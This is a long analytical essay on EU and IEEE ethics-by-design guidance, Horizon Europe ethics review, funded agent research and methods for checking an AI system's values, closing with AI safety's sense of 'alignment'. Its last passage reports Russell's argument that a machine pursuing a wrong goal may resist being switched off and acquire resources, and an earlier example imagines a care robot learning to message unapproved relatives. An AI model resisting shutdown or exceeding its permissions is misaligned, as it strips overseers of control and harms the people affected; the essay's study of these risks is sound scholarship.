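Ethics by Design has five layers, which run from the abstract to the specific. The first consists of six principles: human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. The second consists of ethics requirements, the conditions that a system must meet. The third consists of tasks for the developers. In the fourth, the team fits these tasks into its existing development method, and in the fifth it picks tools, such as standard datasheets for assessing the ethical characteristics of a dataset.

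The principle of transparency, for example, leads to the requirement that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. During design, developers must make sure nothing about the system could pass for a human. During testing, they check whether users understand that it is an AI system. A care robot with a natural voice would need to be tested with patients who become confused in the evening, since a label on its back would not help them.

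The third layer is where the method departs from van de Poel's values hierarchy. His design requirements describe the product, like the floor area of a hen's cage, while most of the tasks in Ethics by Design describe what the team should do. There are 63 of them, spread over six phases of development. The table gives one task from each phase, with an invented application to the care robot:

| Phase | Task | Care robot project |
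|---|---|---|
| Specifying objectives | Consult the people whom the system will affect | The team asks patients, relatives and nurses whether the robot should report refusals at all |
| Specifying requirements | Assess the ethical risks and plan how to reduce them | The team plans for the risk that a relative learns of a refusal |
| High-level design | Include a spoken emergency stop if the system responds to voice commands | The patient can halt the robot by saying "stop" |
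| Collecting data | Assume that data are biased until proven otherwise | The team checks whether its recordings include patients with slurred speech |
| Detailed design | Check the algorithms for bias | Engineers change only the accent in a recording and see whether the robot still recognises the refusal |
| Testing | Treat an ethical failure as seriously as a bug | One message to an unapproved relative holds up the release |

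The procedure can end in the first phase. Under European Commission guidance, a project should not proceed if the system's aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles. If a team cannot technically meet a requirement, the outcome depends on how much the requirement matters for that system. For example, transparency matters more for software that approves loans, which must be able to explain each decision, than for software that books appointments.

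The tasks vary a lot in quality. An engineer can build a spoken emergency stop and show that it works, but nobody could finish considering "all possible negative impacts on relevant groups". The published text also contains what look like leftover comments from a reviewer, including a question about whether to add requirements on data trusts. It probably went through less editing than IEEE 7000.

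### What is compulsory

*Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) explains that Article 19 of the regulation that set up Horizon Europe requires applicants to identify all the foreseeable ethics issues in a project and describe how they will comply with the rules. *Horizon Europe ethics general* (Karatzas, 2022) lists AI as a new entry in the table of issues that applicants fill in, and adds that projects must exercise due diligence about the trustworthiness of any AI they use or develop.

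Ethics by Design itself is optional. The European Commission guidance carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations. Readers can easily miss this because many of its requirements contain the word "MUST" in capitals. Some of these requirements, such as processing personal data lawfully, are binding anyway under data protection law. Others, such as a ban on purposely stimulating attachment to a system, bind only those who adopt the method, unless another rule also imposes them.

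The applicant's form is shorter than the method. The instructions, in the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), list six of the expert group's seven requirements as prerequisites and cover the missing one, technical robustness and safety, in a separate sentence. Horizon Europe applicants then answer five main questions about AI:

- Does the project develop, deploy or use it?
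- Could it stigmatise people or discriminate against them?
- Does it interact with, replace or influence human decisions?
- Could it harm society or the environment?
- Does it raise any other ethical issue, such as deception or addiction?

The care robot team would have to answer yes to the question about human decisions, because the robot affects a patient's choices about medicine. It would then explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important decisions and how patients will know what part the AI plays. A team that cannot yet identify the risks may instead describe how it will look for them later. This is reasonable for basic research, but it lets a team put off the difficult questions.

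Voluntary advice can become binding at this point, which gives cautious applicants a reason to promise little. The self-assessment forms part of the grant agreement, and the Commission may later check or audit what the researchers promised. If the care robot team follows voluntary guidance and writes that a nurse will review the robot's message log every week, it may then have a contractual duty to arrange those reviews.

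Reviewers can counter this by adding requirements. According to Fernandez-Ranada, ethics experts screen the proposals that ranked well enough to reach the main or reserve list. They clear some, flag others and send serious or complex cases to a panel of at least four external experts. The panel can attach conditions, order a later check or require an independent ethics adviser. A proposal can be rejected as ethically unacceptable only after a second assessment, which the Commission holds in exceptional cases only.

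### Has the procedure changed research?

The procedure gives researchers a strong incentive to write about ethics, but they may not design anything differently as a result. When Jansen and colleagues reviewed Ethics by Design in October 2021, they found "not a lot of practice" in the form of actual use cases. SHERPA ran two training courses that month. One drew 39 of the 72 people who had registered, and the other drew 31 of 68. These numbers are tiny for a programme the size of Horizon Europe, although it was only in its first year.

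Fernandez-Ranada describes each stage of the review but doesn't say how many AI projects received conditions or changed their plans. Those figures would be better evidence of the review's effect than the existence of the form. The best test would compare the proposals and finished systems of similar projects from before and after AI was added to the table of issues. For the care robot, an evaluator would want to know whether the team would have added the emergency stop without the procedure.

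The method has had some use outside grants. In 2024, the AI4People Institute used the Commission guidance's definition of ethics by design in a document for a wider audience than grant applicants. Borrowing a definition is a modest form of influence, and the institute already had close ties to the EU's work on AI ethics.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Applicants were still using the instructions of July 2021 when Fernandez-Ranada gave his presentation in March 2026. They describe the AI Act as a proposal "pending adoption", although the EU had adopted it almost two years before his presentation. One of his slides on AI contains only the words "Coming up", which may mean that new guidance is coming.

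Another funder, the international research and innovation network Eureka, has been faster to update its own guide to ethics self-assessment. The June 2025 version, Eureka Network's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2025), added information on how the AI Act is taking effect.

The Commission has kept a different set of guidelines up to date, those on generative AI in research. It revised them on 8 May 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026). Their principles come partly from the guidelines on trustworthy AI, as UKRO's *European Commission Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Research* notes. The additions, summarised in Humboldt University of Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*, include advice to verify the sources and factual claims in AI output. This helps researchers who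 use a chatbot to write a paper about a care robot, but it doesn't help anyone design the robot.

### TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net

In March 2020, less than a year after the EU guidelines came out, the Commission chose four networks of AI research centres to fund. The networks and a project to coordinate them shared a budget of €50 million. One of the four, TAILOR, set out to develop the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI. According to Linköping University (2020), TAILOR's coordinator, Fredrik Heintz, was a member of the EU expert group. More than 130 universities and organisations applied to join, and TAILOR started with 55 partners from 20 countries.

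TAILOR received €12 million and began in September 2020, according to the University of Pisa, a partner. It ended in August 2024, a year later than planned. The network's full title refers to reasoning, learning and optimisation, so agent research was at most one part of a broad subject. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *H2020* describes the network's intended systems as safe, transparent and "respectful of human agency", which closely follows the headings of the expert group's requirements.

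TAILOR also included an entry on the guidelines in its handbook for students and researchers. Pratesi and Straccia wrote the entry, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, and state that they adapted it from the guidelines. They explain the principles, the seven requirements and the assessment list. But they mention the technical methods only in passing and leave out values-by-design, the white and black lists and the sense-plan-act cycle, so a student who read only this entry would not learn that the guidelines cover the architecture of agents.

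Pratesi names explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability as six dimensions of trustworthy AI in *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's website for research results. The list does not include human agency and oversight, although that requirement most directly affects whether a nurse can overrule a robot.

HumanE-AI-Net, another of the four networks, had a closer connection to agents. It also ran from September 2020 to August 2024 and received €12 million, for 53 partners. The participants included the "Agents and Simulated Reality" department of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, according to innovations report's *HumanE-AI-Net*. Umeå University's *Escaped the war in Ukraine now develops AI methods to stop disinformation* mentions that Virginia Dignum led the work on ethics and responsible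 AI.

The research institute fortiss lists ways to embed ethics and European values "as core design considerations" in all AI systems among the network's intended innovations. This describes design for values without using the term. The idea may not have come from the guidelines, because Dignum already knew design for values from Delft. The same caution applies to Heintz. When a member of the group later leads a network, the two may share vocabulary only because people keep using their own words.

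### Hybrid Intelligence and VALAWAI

The Dutch Research Council awarded €19 million to the Hybrid Intelligence Centre in 2019. The centre develops AI that works with people and extends their abilities without replacing them. According to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*, the programme runs until 2029 and its fields include multiagent systems and the ethics of technology. The agent researcher Catholijn Jonker was one of the leading applicants. Delft Design for Values (2019) presents her as the co-applicant for both Delft University of Technology and the institute.

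Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* says that these systems should take account of "ethical, legal and societal values", a phrase too general to trace to the EU guidelines. The award was also public by August 2019, only four months after the final guidelines, so the applicants may well have written much of their proposal before April. Jonker's place in the Delft institute is better evidence of a link to design for values, and does not depend on either set of guidelines.

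One of the centre's four research lines is "responsible" hybrid intelligence. Utrecht University describes a project in this line in which researchers look for ways to verify that a system's behaviour is aligned with legal and moral considerations and to show how far it is aligned. That would help supply the scale missing from EAD's first version, though the project's description does not mention EAD.

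VALAWAI comes closest to making an agent's values the subject of the research. The EU funds it with €3.9 million through its scheme for early-stage research. The Spanish National Research Council coordinates the project, and the contact there is Carles Sierra, a specialist in multiagent systems. On CORDIS, the project defines value-aware AI as AI with a component that performs the function of human moral consciousness. The researchers are building a toolbox for social media, social robots and medical decisions. The European Innovation Council's *VALAWAI* and its related project page describe the aim for robots as behaviour that respects norms and values.

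VALAWAI's researchers use the term "trustworthy AI", but their central idea goes beyond the expert group's. Their system would itself reason about values and justify its behaviour in moral terms, rather than only obey constraints that its developers had derived from values. In *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, their CORDIS report for October 2023 to March 2025, the researchers argue that aligning AI with carefully selected data is not enough.

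Researchers on a much smaller University of Bath project, *A model and architecture for multi context value aware agents* (June 2023 to March 2024), planned to represent people's values and norms explicitly in an agent's reasoning. They wrote that this would "enable ethics-by-design approaches" in which the agents themselves take values into account. The Horizon guidance used the same phrase, but Horizon Europe had set this meaning aside.

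### Did the money change the research?

TAILOR's partners had published more than 100 articles after 18 months, over 50 of them in highly rated outlets, according to their report on CORDIS. The report puts the number of papers with authors from at least two partners at "more than 14". This number is low partly because the pandemic had prevented travel, but many of the other papers may have come from work that the partners would have done without the network.

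A paper that credits a grant does not by itself show that the grant changed the research. Funders choose groups with a record in the subject, so agent researchers who worked on norms and values before 2019 were well placed to win money for trustworthy AI. They could then continue much the same research under that name. Comparing them with unsuccessful applicants would help, but this would be difficult for TAILOR because around 100 other laboratories joined as network members and could also apply to its fund for joint projects and research visits.

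The handbook is firmer evidence, because its entry on the guidelines could not have existed without them. VALAWAI is the strongest evidence that funding affected the agent research itself. Its grant pays several institutions to test one idea on robots, social media and medical decisions. A single research group would struggle to do that on its ordinary budget, though the grant explains the scale of the work more clearly than it explains where the idea came from.

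## What agent researchers took from the guidelines and what they gave them

Some of the people who wrote the guidelines also did research on agents and robots, so they could carry ideas in both directions. In the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD), IEEE names Raja Chatila as chair of its initiative's executive committee and Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi as members. All three also sat on the EU expert group. The Commission appointed Dignum to it in June 2018, according to TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group on AI* (2018).

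| Researcher | Role in IEEE's initiative | Field before the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Dignum, Delft and later Umeå | Executive committee | Multiagent systems; turning values into software requirements |
| Francesca Rossi, IBM | Executive committee; co-chair of the committee on embedding values | How programs represent and combine people's preferences |
| Raja Chatila, Sorbonne University | Chair of the executive committee; co-chair of the committee on research and design methods | Robotics |

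Three people could not dictate the EU text, since the group ended with 50 experts, 23 from industry and 17 from universities (European Commission, 2022). But a few specialists can easily supply the ideas for a technical passage when most of their colleagues have no strong views about it. Dignum's earlier publications show which ideas she could have supplied.

### Dignum's work before the EU guidelines

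*Design for values in software development* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Tan, 2015) brought van de Poel's values hierarchy into software engineering. *Social Responsibility in System Design*, Aldewereld and Dignum's summary of that chapter, describes the problem they wanted to solve. A team turns a value such as privacy into requirements at the start of a project and then works only with the requirements. Later programmers no longer know why a feature exists, so they can't tell whether a different feature would serve the same value. Aldewereld and Dignum thought value sensitive design had not helped much because it had "remained at a philosophical level".

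Their framework records how a system's values, domain and architecture are connected, from general ideas down to running code. They illustrate it with a website for Delft's free online courses. The site asks permission before it stores a cookie, and the record links this request to a norm about consent, and that norm to privacy. A text-to-speech service assists people with impairments, which serves equality. If Delft replaced the site with a tablet app that has no cookies, the developers could trace the old request back to privacy and protect that value in another way, for example by keeping the data on the tablet and making all communication anonymous.

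The EU group's "values-by-design" calls for much the same kind of links, and the group's draft cites the van de Poel paper that Aldewereld and Dignum had built on. Dignum is therefore a plausible source of the passage. So is Aimee van Wynsberghe, who also came from Delft, and the guidelines don't list who drafted each part.

*Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) applied the hierarchy to agents a year before the EU group existed. Dignum proposed that AI should rest on accountability, responsibility and transparency. Accountability means that a system's decisions can be explained from its algorithms and data, responsibility means that a clear chain connects each decision to the people behind it, and transparency means that outsiders can inspect how the system works. She also presented these principles to a policy audience in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2017), published by the International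 Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

*Responsible Autonomy* also sets out four ways to decide what an agent does when values conflict. For the care robot and a refused heart tablet, they might work like this:

| Who or what decides | Care robot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The robot asks the nurse on call | The nurse needs enough information in time to judge |
| Rules built into the surroundings | The pill dispenser reports missed doses under a policy agreed in advance, so the robot never faces the choice | Someone has to foresee the conflict |
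| The agent itself | The robot weighs health against privacy and explains its decision | It needs to reason about morality in real time |
| Chance | The robot picks an option at random | Nobody is accountable or responsible for the choice |

Two of Dignum's three principles, accountability and transparency, later appeared among the EU group's seven requirements. The guidelines also include human oversight, which can be "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" or "human-in-command", according to the summary in *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day* by ALLAI, which Dignum co-founded. This is weak evidence of her influence, because many other lists of principles included accountability and transparency, and Dignum herself took "human-in-the-loop" from control engineering. The links between values and implementation are better evidence because they are more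 distinctive and came with a citation.

Research also seems to have shaped IEEE's text. The psychologist Bertram Malle co-chaired the committee for embedding values with Rossi. Dignum reports that in 2015 a study led by Malle found that people expect a robot to act in a moral dilemma where they might accept inaction from a person, and that they blame the robot more for failing to act. The study predates all three versions of EAD, which makes a closely related point when it argues against giving robots exactly the same norms as humans.

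### Checking an agent from outside: the glass box

The EU group wanted engineers to put constraints inside an agent, at the points where it senses, plans and acts. An outside inspector often can't look inside, because the manufacturer keeps the code secret or the agent is a neural network with no readable rules. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Andrea Aler Tubella, Andreas Theodorou, Frank Dignum and Virginia Dignum propose building a transparent box around the system and checking only what enters and leaves it.

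The method has two stages. In the interpretation stage, stakeholders and designers turn a value into norms and the norms into requirements on inputs and outputs. They record each step as a statement of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In a mortgage application, for instance, giving the bank only the information that the tax agency already has might count as respecting privacy. To follow that norm, the bank limits its application form to this information. Logicians have formalized "counts as", so a program can store the statement together with the context in which it holds.

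In the observation stage, an inspector checks the requirements by mathematical proof, simulation or monitoring. The team's main example is software that decides on mortgages, where "fair" can mean at least three things:

| Fairness | Possible norm | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Between bank and customer | The bank lends if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income | One application and the decision on it |
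| Between customers | People in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes within $100 of each other, get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000 | Many applications |
| Over time | The bank does not change its policy drastically without warning | Decisions from different dates |

The team does not defend these particular figures. They point out that the choice of figures can introduce bias, because a bank that estimates income over ten years will favour people with permanent jobs over temporary staff.

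Values can also conflict. The team imagines a couple who qualify today but are expecting a child and plan to work part-time afterwards, which will cut their income by a quarter. If their payments take 28% of their income now (a figure added here for illustration), they will take about 37% after the birth. Fairness to the bank might require the couple to mention the baby, while privacy might allow them not to. Under the tax-agency norm, privacy takes priority, and anyone who disagrees can see which norm to dispute.

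A norm must also be practical to check, and a strict limit can stop working when conditions change. Suppose the bank may charge at most 1.5 times the central bank's interest rate. With a central rate of 4%, the limit is 6%, but if the central rate falls to zero, the bank can't charge any interest. A limit of two percentage points above the central rate would still let the bank charge interest, but the team suspects that it would be too loose to ensure much fairness. Comparing every decision with all earlier ones would be closer to what people mean by fairness, but very inefficient.

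In their summary, the team write that staying inside the box guarantees that a system adheres to the value. That holds only if the interpretation of the value is right. A bank could pass every check and still use a ten-year income forecast that shuts out temporary workers. The team are more careful when they describe the observation stage, where they write that checking the requirements approximates checking the value.

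The method also suits a mortgage program better than a care robot. A mortgage application consists mostly of numbers, whereas the robot receives camera images and sound. The inspector must decide whether a recording shows a refusal before checking whether the robot reported it. An automatic check would need its own vision software, which might be just as opaque as the robot.

The team left the hardest engineering for later, including a formal language for the requirements and working glass boxes for real systems. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence: From Principles to Practice* (2022), Dignum wrote that her group was still developing the framework.

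The guidelines play almost no part in the method. A footnote lists the EU and IEEE, alongside the United Nations, a British research council and the computing society ACM, as examples of bodies that have produced or announced statements of principles. The team comments that such statements often lack a precise account of how to interpret values in a concrete application. To fill that gap, the team used van de Poel's hierarchy and older work on norms.

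### Intended, embodied and realised values

The guidelines matter more in van de Poel's *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2020). He opens with the EU group's four principles and several of IEEE's, and asks how anyone could verify that an AI system respects them. His answer depends on distinguishing what designers want, what they build and what happens afterwards.

Suppose the care robot's designers want it to protect privacy. Privacy is then an intended value, even if a programming error makes the robot send every message to the patient's whole address book. If the robot messages only approved people when staff use it properly, and does so because the designers built it that way, it embodies privacy. If a nurse then reads a message aloud in the dining room, privacy is not a realised value, even though nothing is wrong with the robot.

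An object therefore embodies a value if somebody designed it for that value and using it properly promotes the value because of that design. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety. People can kill with a bread knife, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, because it was meant to improve the patient's well-being but fails to.

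These distinctions help people decide what to fix. The care home should train its staff after the dining room incident, while the engineers should change the robot after the address book error. If the robot has an effect nobody considered, such as relatives visiting less because its reports reassure them, the designers may need to add a value to their list.

Effects of that last kind are also the hardest for van de Poel's account to handle. He gives the example of a recommender system that systematically traps people in filter bubbles, although its designers never intended this. By his definition, the system does not embody disrespect or untruth, which seems too lenient toward the company. He replies that once a harm occurs systematically, the designers have a duty to design against it, and that the system meanwhile fails to embody the opposite, positive value.

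Van de Poel's definition is reasonable as a view about responsibility, since the company can no longer excuse itself by saying that it meant no harm. But it adds work to verifying the values in the guidelines. If two robots behave identically but one protects privacy only by accident, then only the other embodies privacy. A glass box would give both the same result, so an inspector applying the definition would need evidence of the designers' intentions, such as the value register that IEEE 7000 requires.

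Van de Poel then extends the definition from single objects to whole AI systems. These consist of ordinary technical objects, people, the social rules that people follow, artificial agents, and the rules in code that regulate those agents, which he calls technical norms. A system can embody a value even if some of its parts don't, as long as it promotes the value because of the parts that somebody designed for that value.

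Unlike dikes and knives, agents that learn can "disembody" a value after their designers have finished. The care robot might learn that nurses answer faster when it also messages the patient's daughter, and start copying her in. Van de Poel therefore suggests that designers may sometimes do better to put values into the norms that regulate agents than into the agents themselves, and perhaps make some of those norms unchangeable. A fixed rule about who can receive messages would block the one to the daughter, whatever the robot had learned. He also wants people to keep monitoring and redesigning the system.

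For technical norms, van de Poel draws on research into normative multiagent systems, where programmers had written such norms for years. His core definition comes from a 2014 paper he wrote with the philosopher Peter Kroes. He took from the guidelines a list of values to verify and a reason to extend his definition to AI. Both matter, but little of his method comes from the guidelines.

### A degree of value alignment

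Van de Poel's definition can be used to judge whether a system embodies a value, but not how much one rule promotes that value compared with another. In *Value alignment* (2021), Sierra, Osman and colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona proposed measuring this with a number.

- **A world** consists of states, actions and transitions. A transition is a single step in which an action leads from one state to another.
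- **A value** is a set of preferences between states, held by a particular person or agent. Prf(*s*, *s*′) says how much that person prefers state *s*′ to state *s* with respect to the value. It ranges from −1 (much worse) through 0 (no difference) to 1 (much better).
- **A norm** changes the transitions. With a 20% income tax, for example, payday leads to a state in which you have 80% of your salary.
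- **A path** is a sequence of transitions in which each one starts where the last one ended.

The degree of alignment of a norm *n* with a value *v* is the average change in preference over all the transitions on all the paths that are possible under the norm:

Algn(*n*, *v*) = (sum of Prf over every transition on every path) ÷ (total number of transitions on those paths)

The norm tends to promote the value if the result is positive and to harm it if the result is negative. Since most worlds have far too many paths to list, Sierra and colleagues suggest randomly sampling paths of a fixed length.

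Suppose the care robot's designers want to compare two norms from the patient's point of view. Under one, the robot always tells the nurse about a refusal. Under the other, it asks again and tells the nurse only after a second refusal. Each norm allows two paths of two transitions, and all the scores are invented:

| Norm | Path | Changes in autonomy | Changes in health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tell the nurse | She refuses on purpose, and the robot tells the nurse | 0, −0.6 | 0, 0.4 |
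| Always tell the nurse | She refuses because she is drowsy, and the robot tells the nurse | 0, −0.2 | 0, 0.4 |
| Tell the nurse after a second refusal | She refuses, then falls asleep before the robot can ask again | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Tell the nurse after a second refusal | She refuses, then refuses again, and the robot tells the nurse | 0, −0.2 | 0, 0.2 |

"Always tell the nurse" scores (0 − 0.6 + 0 − 0.2) ÷ 4 = −0.2 for autonomy and (0 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.2 for health. "Tell the nurse after a second refusal" scores −0.05 for autonomy and 0.05 for health. Waiting for a second refusal scores 0.15 higher for autonomy and 0.15 lower for health.

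Sierra and colleagues tried the formula on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 9. The researchers compared three norms: no tax, a progressive tax that takes 3 points from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and a flat tax of one third. They ran 20,000 random games of ten rounds for each case and measured how well each norm matched one player's idea of "equality".

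If equality meant a small relative gap between the players' totals, the progressive tax worked best whenever one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because it takes the same share from both players and leaves the relative gap unchanged. When both players chose at random, no norm did clearly better than the others, since the players' totals tended to even out anyway.

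The researchers also tried a cynical player for whom "equality" meant his own gain. If he always cooperated, having no tax scored best and the progressive tax scored worst. The ranking of the norms therefore depended on how the player defined "equality". Somebody has to settle that definition before the calculation starts, just as the designers of the care robot have to decide what "privacy" means.

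Montes and Sierra (2020) used the formula to define "value equilibria", modelled on the Nash equilibria of game theory, in which no player can do better by being the only one to change strategy. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023) notes that agent researchers often assume a function that measures how far a norm promotes a value, but rarely define it mathematically. It names Sierra and colleagues as an exception.

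### What the number hides

In the care robot example, the average autonomy score of −0.2 hides the worst case. It combines a mild intrusion on a drowsy patient with a serious one on a patient who refused deliberately. If the designers had set a minimum of −0.5 for any single step, "Always tell the nurse" would have failed. Averaging over people causes the same problem, because the average can look acceptable when thirty residents don't mind and ten mind a great deal.

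The formula also treats every path as equally likely, which Sierra and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The autonomy score of "Always tell the nurse" rises from −0.2 to −0.12 if only one refusal in ten is deliberate, and falls to −0.28 if nine in ten are. So the same rule could suit a ward of confused patients but be wrong for people living independently at home.

The result also depends on how the programmer divides an action into steps. Suppose "tell the nurse" becomes two transitions, writing the message and sending it. There are now six transitions in total, and the autonomy score changes from −0.2 to about −0.13, although the robot does exactly what it did before. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) averages within each path first and then across paths, so long paths no longer outweigh short ones, but extra neutral steps still dilute the average within a path. Its formula also omits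 the probabilities of the paths, although it is meant for Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning under uncertainty.

Temporary harms can have no effect on the result. If each state has a score and a preference is the difference between two scores, as with the gap between the players' totals, the intermediate scores along a path cancel out, leaving only the first and last. A robot that tells a neighbour about a refusal and later regains the patient's trust could then score as well as one that kept quiet. Sierra and colleagues suggest that the variance of the preferences might be informative, and it would help to reveal such rises and falls.

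When values are combined, the result again depends on their weights. If autonomy and health count equally, both norms in the example score 0, as would a robot that changed nothing. Doubling the weight of health favours "Always tell the nurse", while doubling the weight of autonomy favours waiting for the second refusal. The same difficulty arose in van de Poel's comparison of three designs, and there is a theoretical reason for it. In a handbook chapter summarised by the Delft Design for Values Institute, van de Poel argues that Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to conflicts between values. Under this theorem, no procedure can combine rankings on several criteria into an overall ranking without violating at least one condition that seems minimally reasonable. A designer can avoid this problem by assuming that autonomy and health share a common scale, as the formula does, but has to justify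 that assumption.

The scores are the weakest part. Sierra and colleagues say that preferences should depend on measurable properties of a state, such as whether men and women receive the same salary, but leave the function connecting the two for future work. Nobody has shown by measurement that telling the nurse takes away 0.6 of a patient's autonomy. In another chapter of the Delft handbook, Kroes and van de Poel compare measuring values with measuring physical quantities. An engineer can check a thermometer against well-tested theories and other instruments, but there are no comparable theories and instruments for autonomy, so every measure of it rests on further value judgements. Kroes and van de Poel don't conclude that such measures are arbitrary, because technical standards can record a reasonable consensus on how to make them.

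These problems limit how a regulator could use the number. Version 1 of EAD called for a checkable minimum level of value alignment without giving a scale. The number provides a scale, from −1 to 1, but a manufacturer who is allowed to choose the states, the steps and the preferences can probably reach any minimum. The number is more useful inside a design team, where everyone compares norms on the same assumptions and can see how the ranking changes when an assumption changes.

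The degree of alignment would also work better as a second test than as the only one. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes norms, which define what an agent may do, from value systems, which rank the options by preference. The care robot's designers could follow this division by first rejecting any rule that lets the robot threaten or deceive a patient, however high its average, and then using the degree of alignment to compare the remaining rules. This would also respect the EU group's refusal to trade off human dignity.

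### What agent papers cite

If the guidelines changed how researchers build agents, the guidelines' definitions or procedures should appear in the technical parts of papers. *Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?* (2018) came out of a meeting at a conference on multiagent systems, and its 19 authors include Dignum and Chatila. They ask whether anyone can, or should, build agents that reason about ethics. They borrow one idea from EAD, a "why-did-you-do-that button" that makes a robot explain its last action. A patient could press it to find out why a care robot had called the nurse.

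*Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (2019) deals with the problem that an AI system has to serve people whose values conflict. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) is a study of industry rather than a proposal for building agents, but it draws on EAD more directly than the others.

| Paper | Use of the guidelines | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Dignum, *Responsible Autonomy*, 2017 | Names IEEE's initiative among several others | Context |
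| *Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?*, 2018 | Takes the explanation button from EAD | Design idea |
| *Governance by Glass-Box*, 2019 | Lists the EU and IEEE in a footnote | Motivation |
| *Norms for Beneficial A.I.*, 2019 | Summarises the EU group's three components and seven requirements | Background |
| *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, 2019 | Bases its concept of accountability partly on EAD and partly on Dignum | Definition |
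| Van de Poel, 2020 | Starts from the values in both guidelines and asks how to verify them | Research question |
| Sierra and colleagues, 2021 | Cite EAD Version 2 once | Background |

These seven papers are an illustrative sample rather than a random one, and Dignum co-wrote three of them. In them, the guidelines serve mostly as context or motivation. Only two of the papers contribute a technical method for agents, one on the glass box and one on the degree of alignment, and neither uses IEEE's procedure for identifying a community's norms or the EU group's white and black lists.

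Sierra and colleagues describe three approaches to putting values into intelligent systems: guidelines and standards, value-based design, and proof that a system complies with values. They place their own work in the third and cite EAD only as an example of the first. They cite van de Poel's 2013 paper both as an example of the second and to support their own assumption that values show in the consequences of actions. Their reference list credits all of EAD, which a large group of volunteers produced, to a single author, "A. Rizzo".

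Later papers also take their central ideas from elsewhere. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) bases its model of values on social psychology. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) uses Dignum's definitions of accountability, responsibility and transparency.

Researchers in human-computer interaction, a neighbouring field, have relied more heavily on the EU text. *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2022) sets out the group's four principles and explains how requirements such as human oversight and data governance build on them. The guidelines are easier to use in that field because they describe what people need from a system in far more detail than they describe how an agent should represent a norm.

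### Influence or parallel development?

The parts of the glass box are older than the guidelines. The glass box paper cites van de Poel's hierarchy, logical accounts of "counts as" from 1995, and work from 2007 on translating human regulations into rules for software agents. The degree of alignment also builds on work that predates the guidelines. Researchers studying automated argument had linked actions to the values they promote by 2003, and others had defined values as preference orders by 2010. Sierra and colleagues published a first version of their paper in 2019, well before the EU funded the VALAWAI project. Both methods could have been developed even if neither IEEE nor the Commission had published anything.

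Citations in introductions don't show whether the guidelines influenced the research. They are equally likely whether the guidelines made a problem seem worth solving, as a defender could argue, or researchers added a fashionable reference to work already under way. Distinguishing the two requires evidence that the research changed direction.

Van de Poel's 2020 paper is the best candidate for work influenced by the guidelines, since he extended an existing definition to AI to check the values they listed. Dignum's work shows less change. From the online-course website to the glass box, she and her colleagues kept recording how values lead to requirements, though some of their vocabulary changed. In 2017 she wrote mainly of "responsible" AI, and by 2019 the glass-box team also used the EU group's phrase "trustworthy AI". She had helped to write the guidelines by then, so the phrase may reflect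 her work in the group more than the effect of the published text.

The case that agent researchers influenced the guidelines is stronger than the case for the reverse. Dignum had applied van de Poel's hierarchy to software and agents before she joined the EU group, and the group's passage on linking principles to implementation resembles that work. Minutes or early drafts showing who proposed "values-by-design" could settle the matter.

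## "Ethically aligned" and the AI safety meaning of "aligned"

Sierra and colleagues called their measure a degree of "value alignment", a term already common in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent accidents and catastrophes with AI. IEEE had used a similar word in the title of *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD). The IEEE and AI safety usages overlap, and both appeared in the same document in 2016, but a system can be aligned in one sense and badly misaligned in the other.

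### Value alignment before IEEE's guidelines

Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, was writing about alignment two years before Version 1 of EAD. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge, Russell (2014) warned about "value misalignment" in machines that are increasingly good at making decisions. If such machines became more capable than people, he wrote, the result might even be the end of the human species. Household robots and self-driving cars would also need to share much of the human value system, which gave him a more ordinary reason for studying the problem.

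In a set of slides, Russell illustrates misalignment with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Russell also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. In both cases, the danger is that a machine or magic power does exactly what someone asked.

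On his next slide, Russell explains why a wrong goal could be hard to correct. A machine is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running and acquires more resources. It may therefore resist being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

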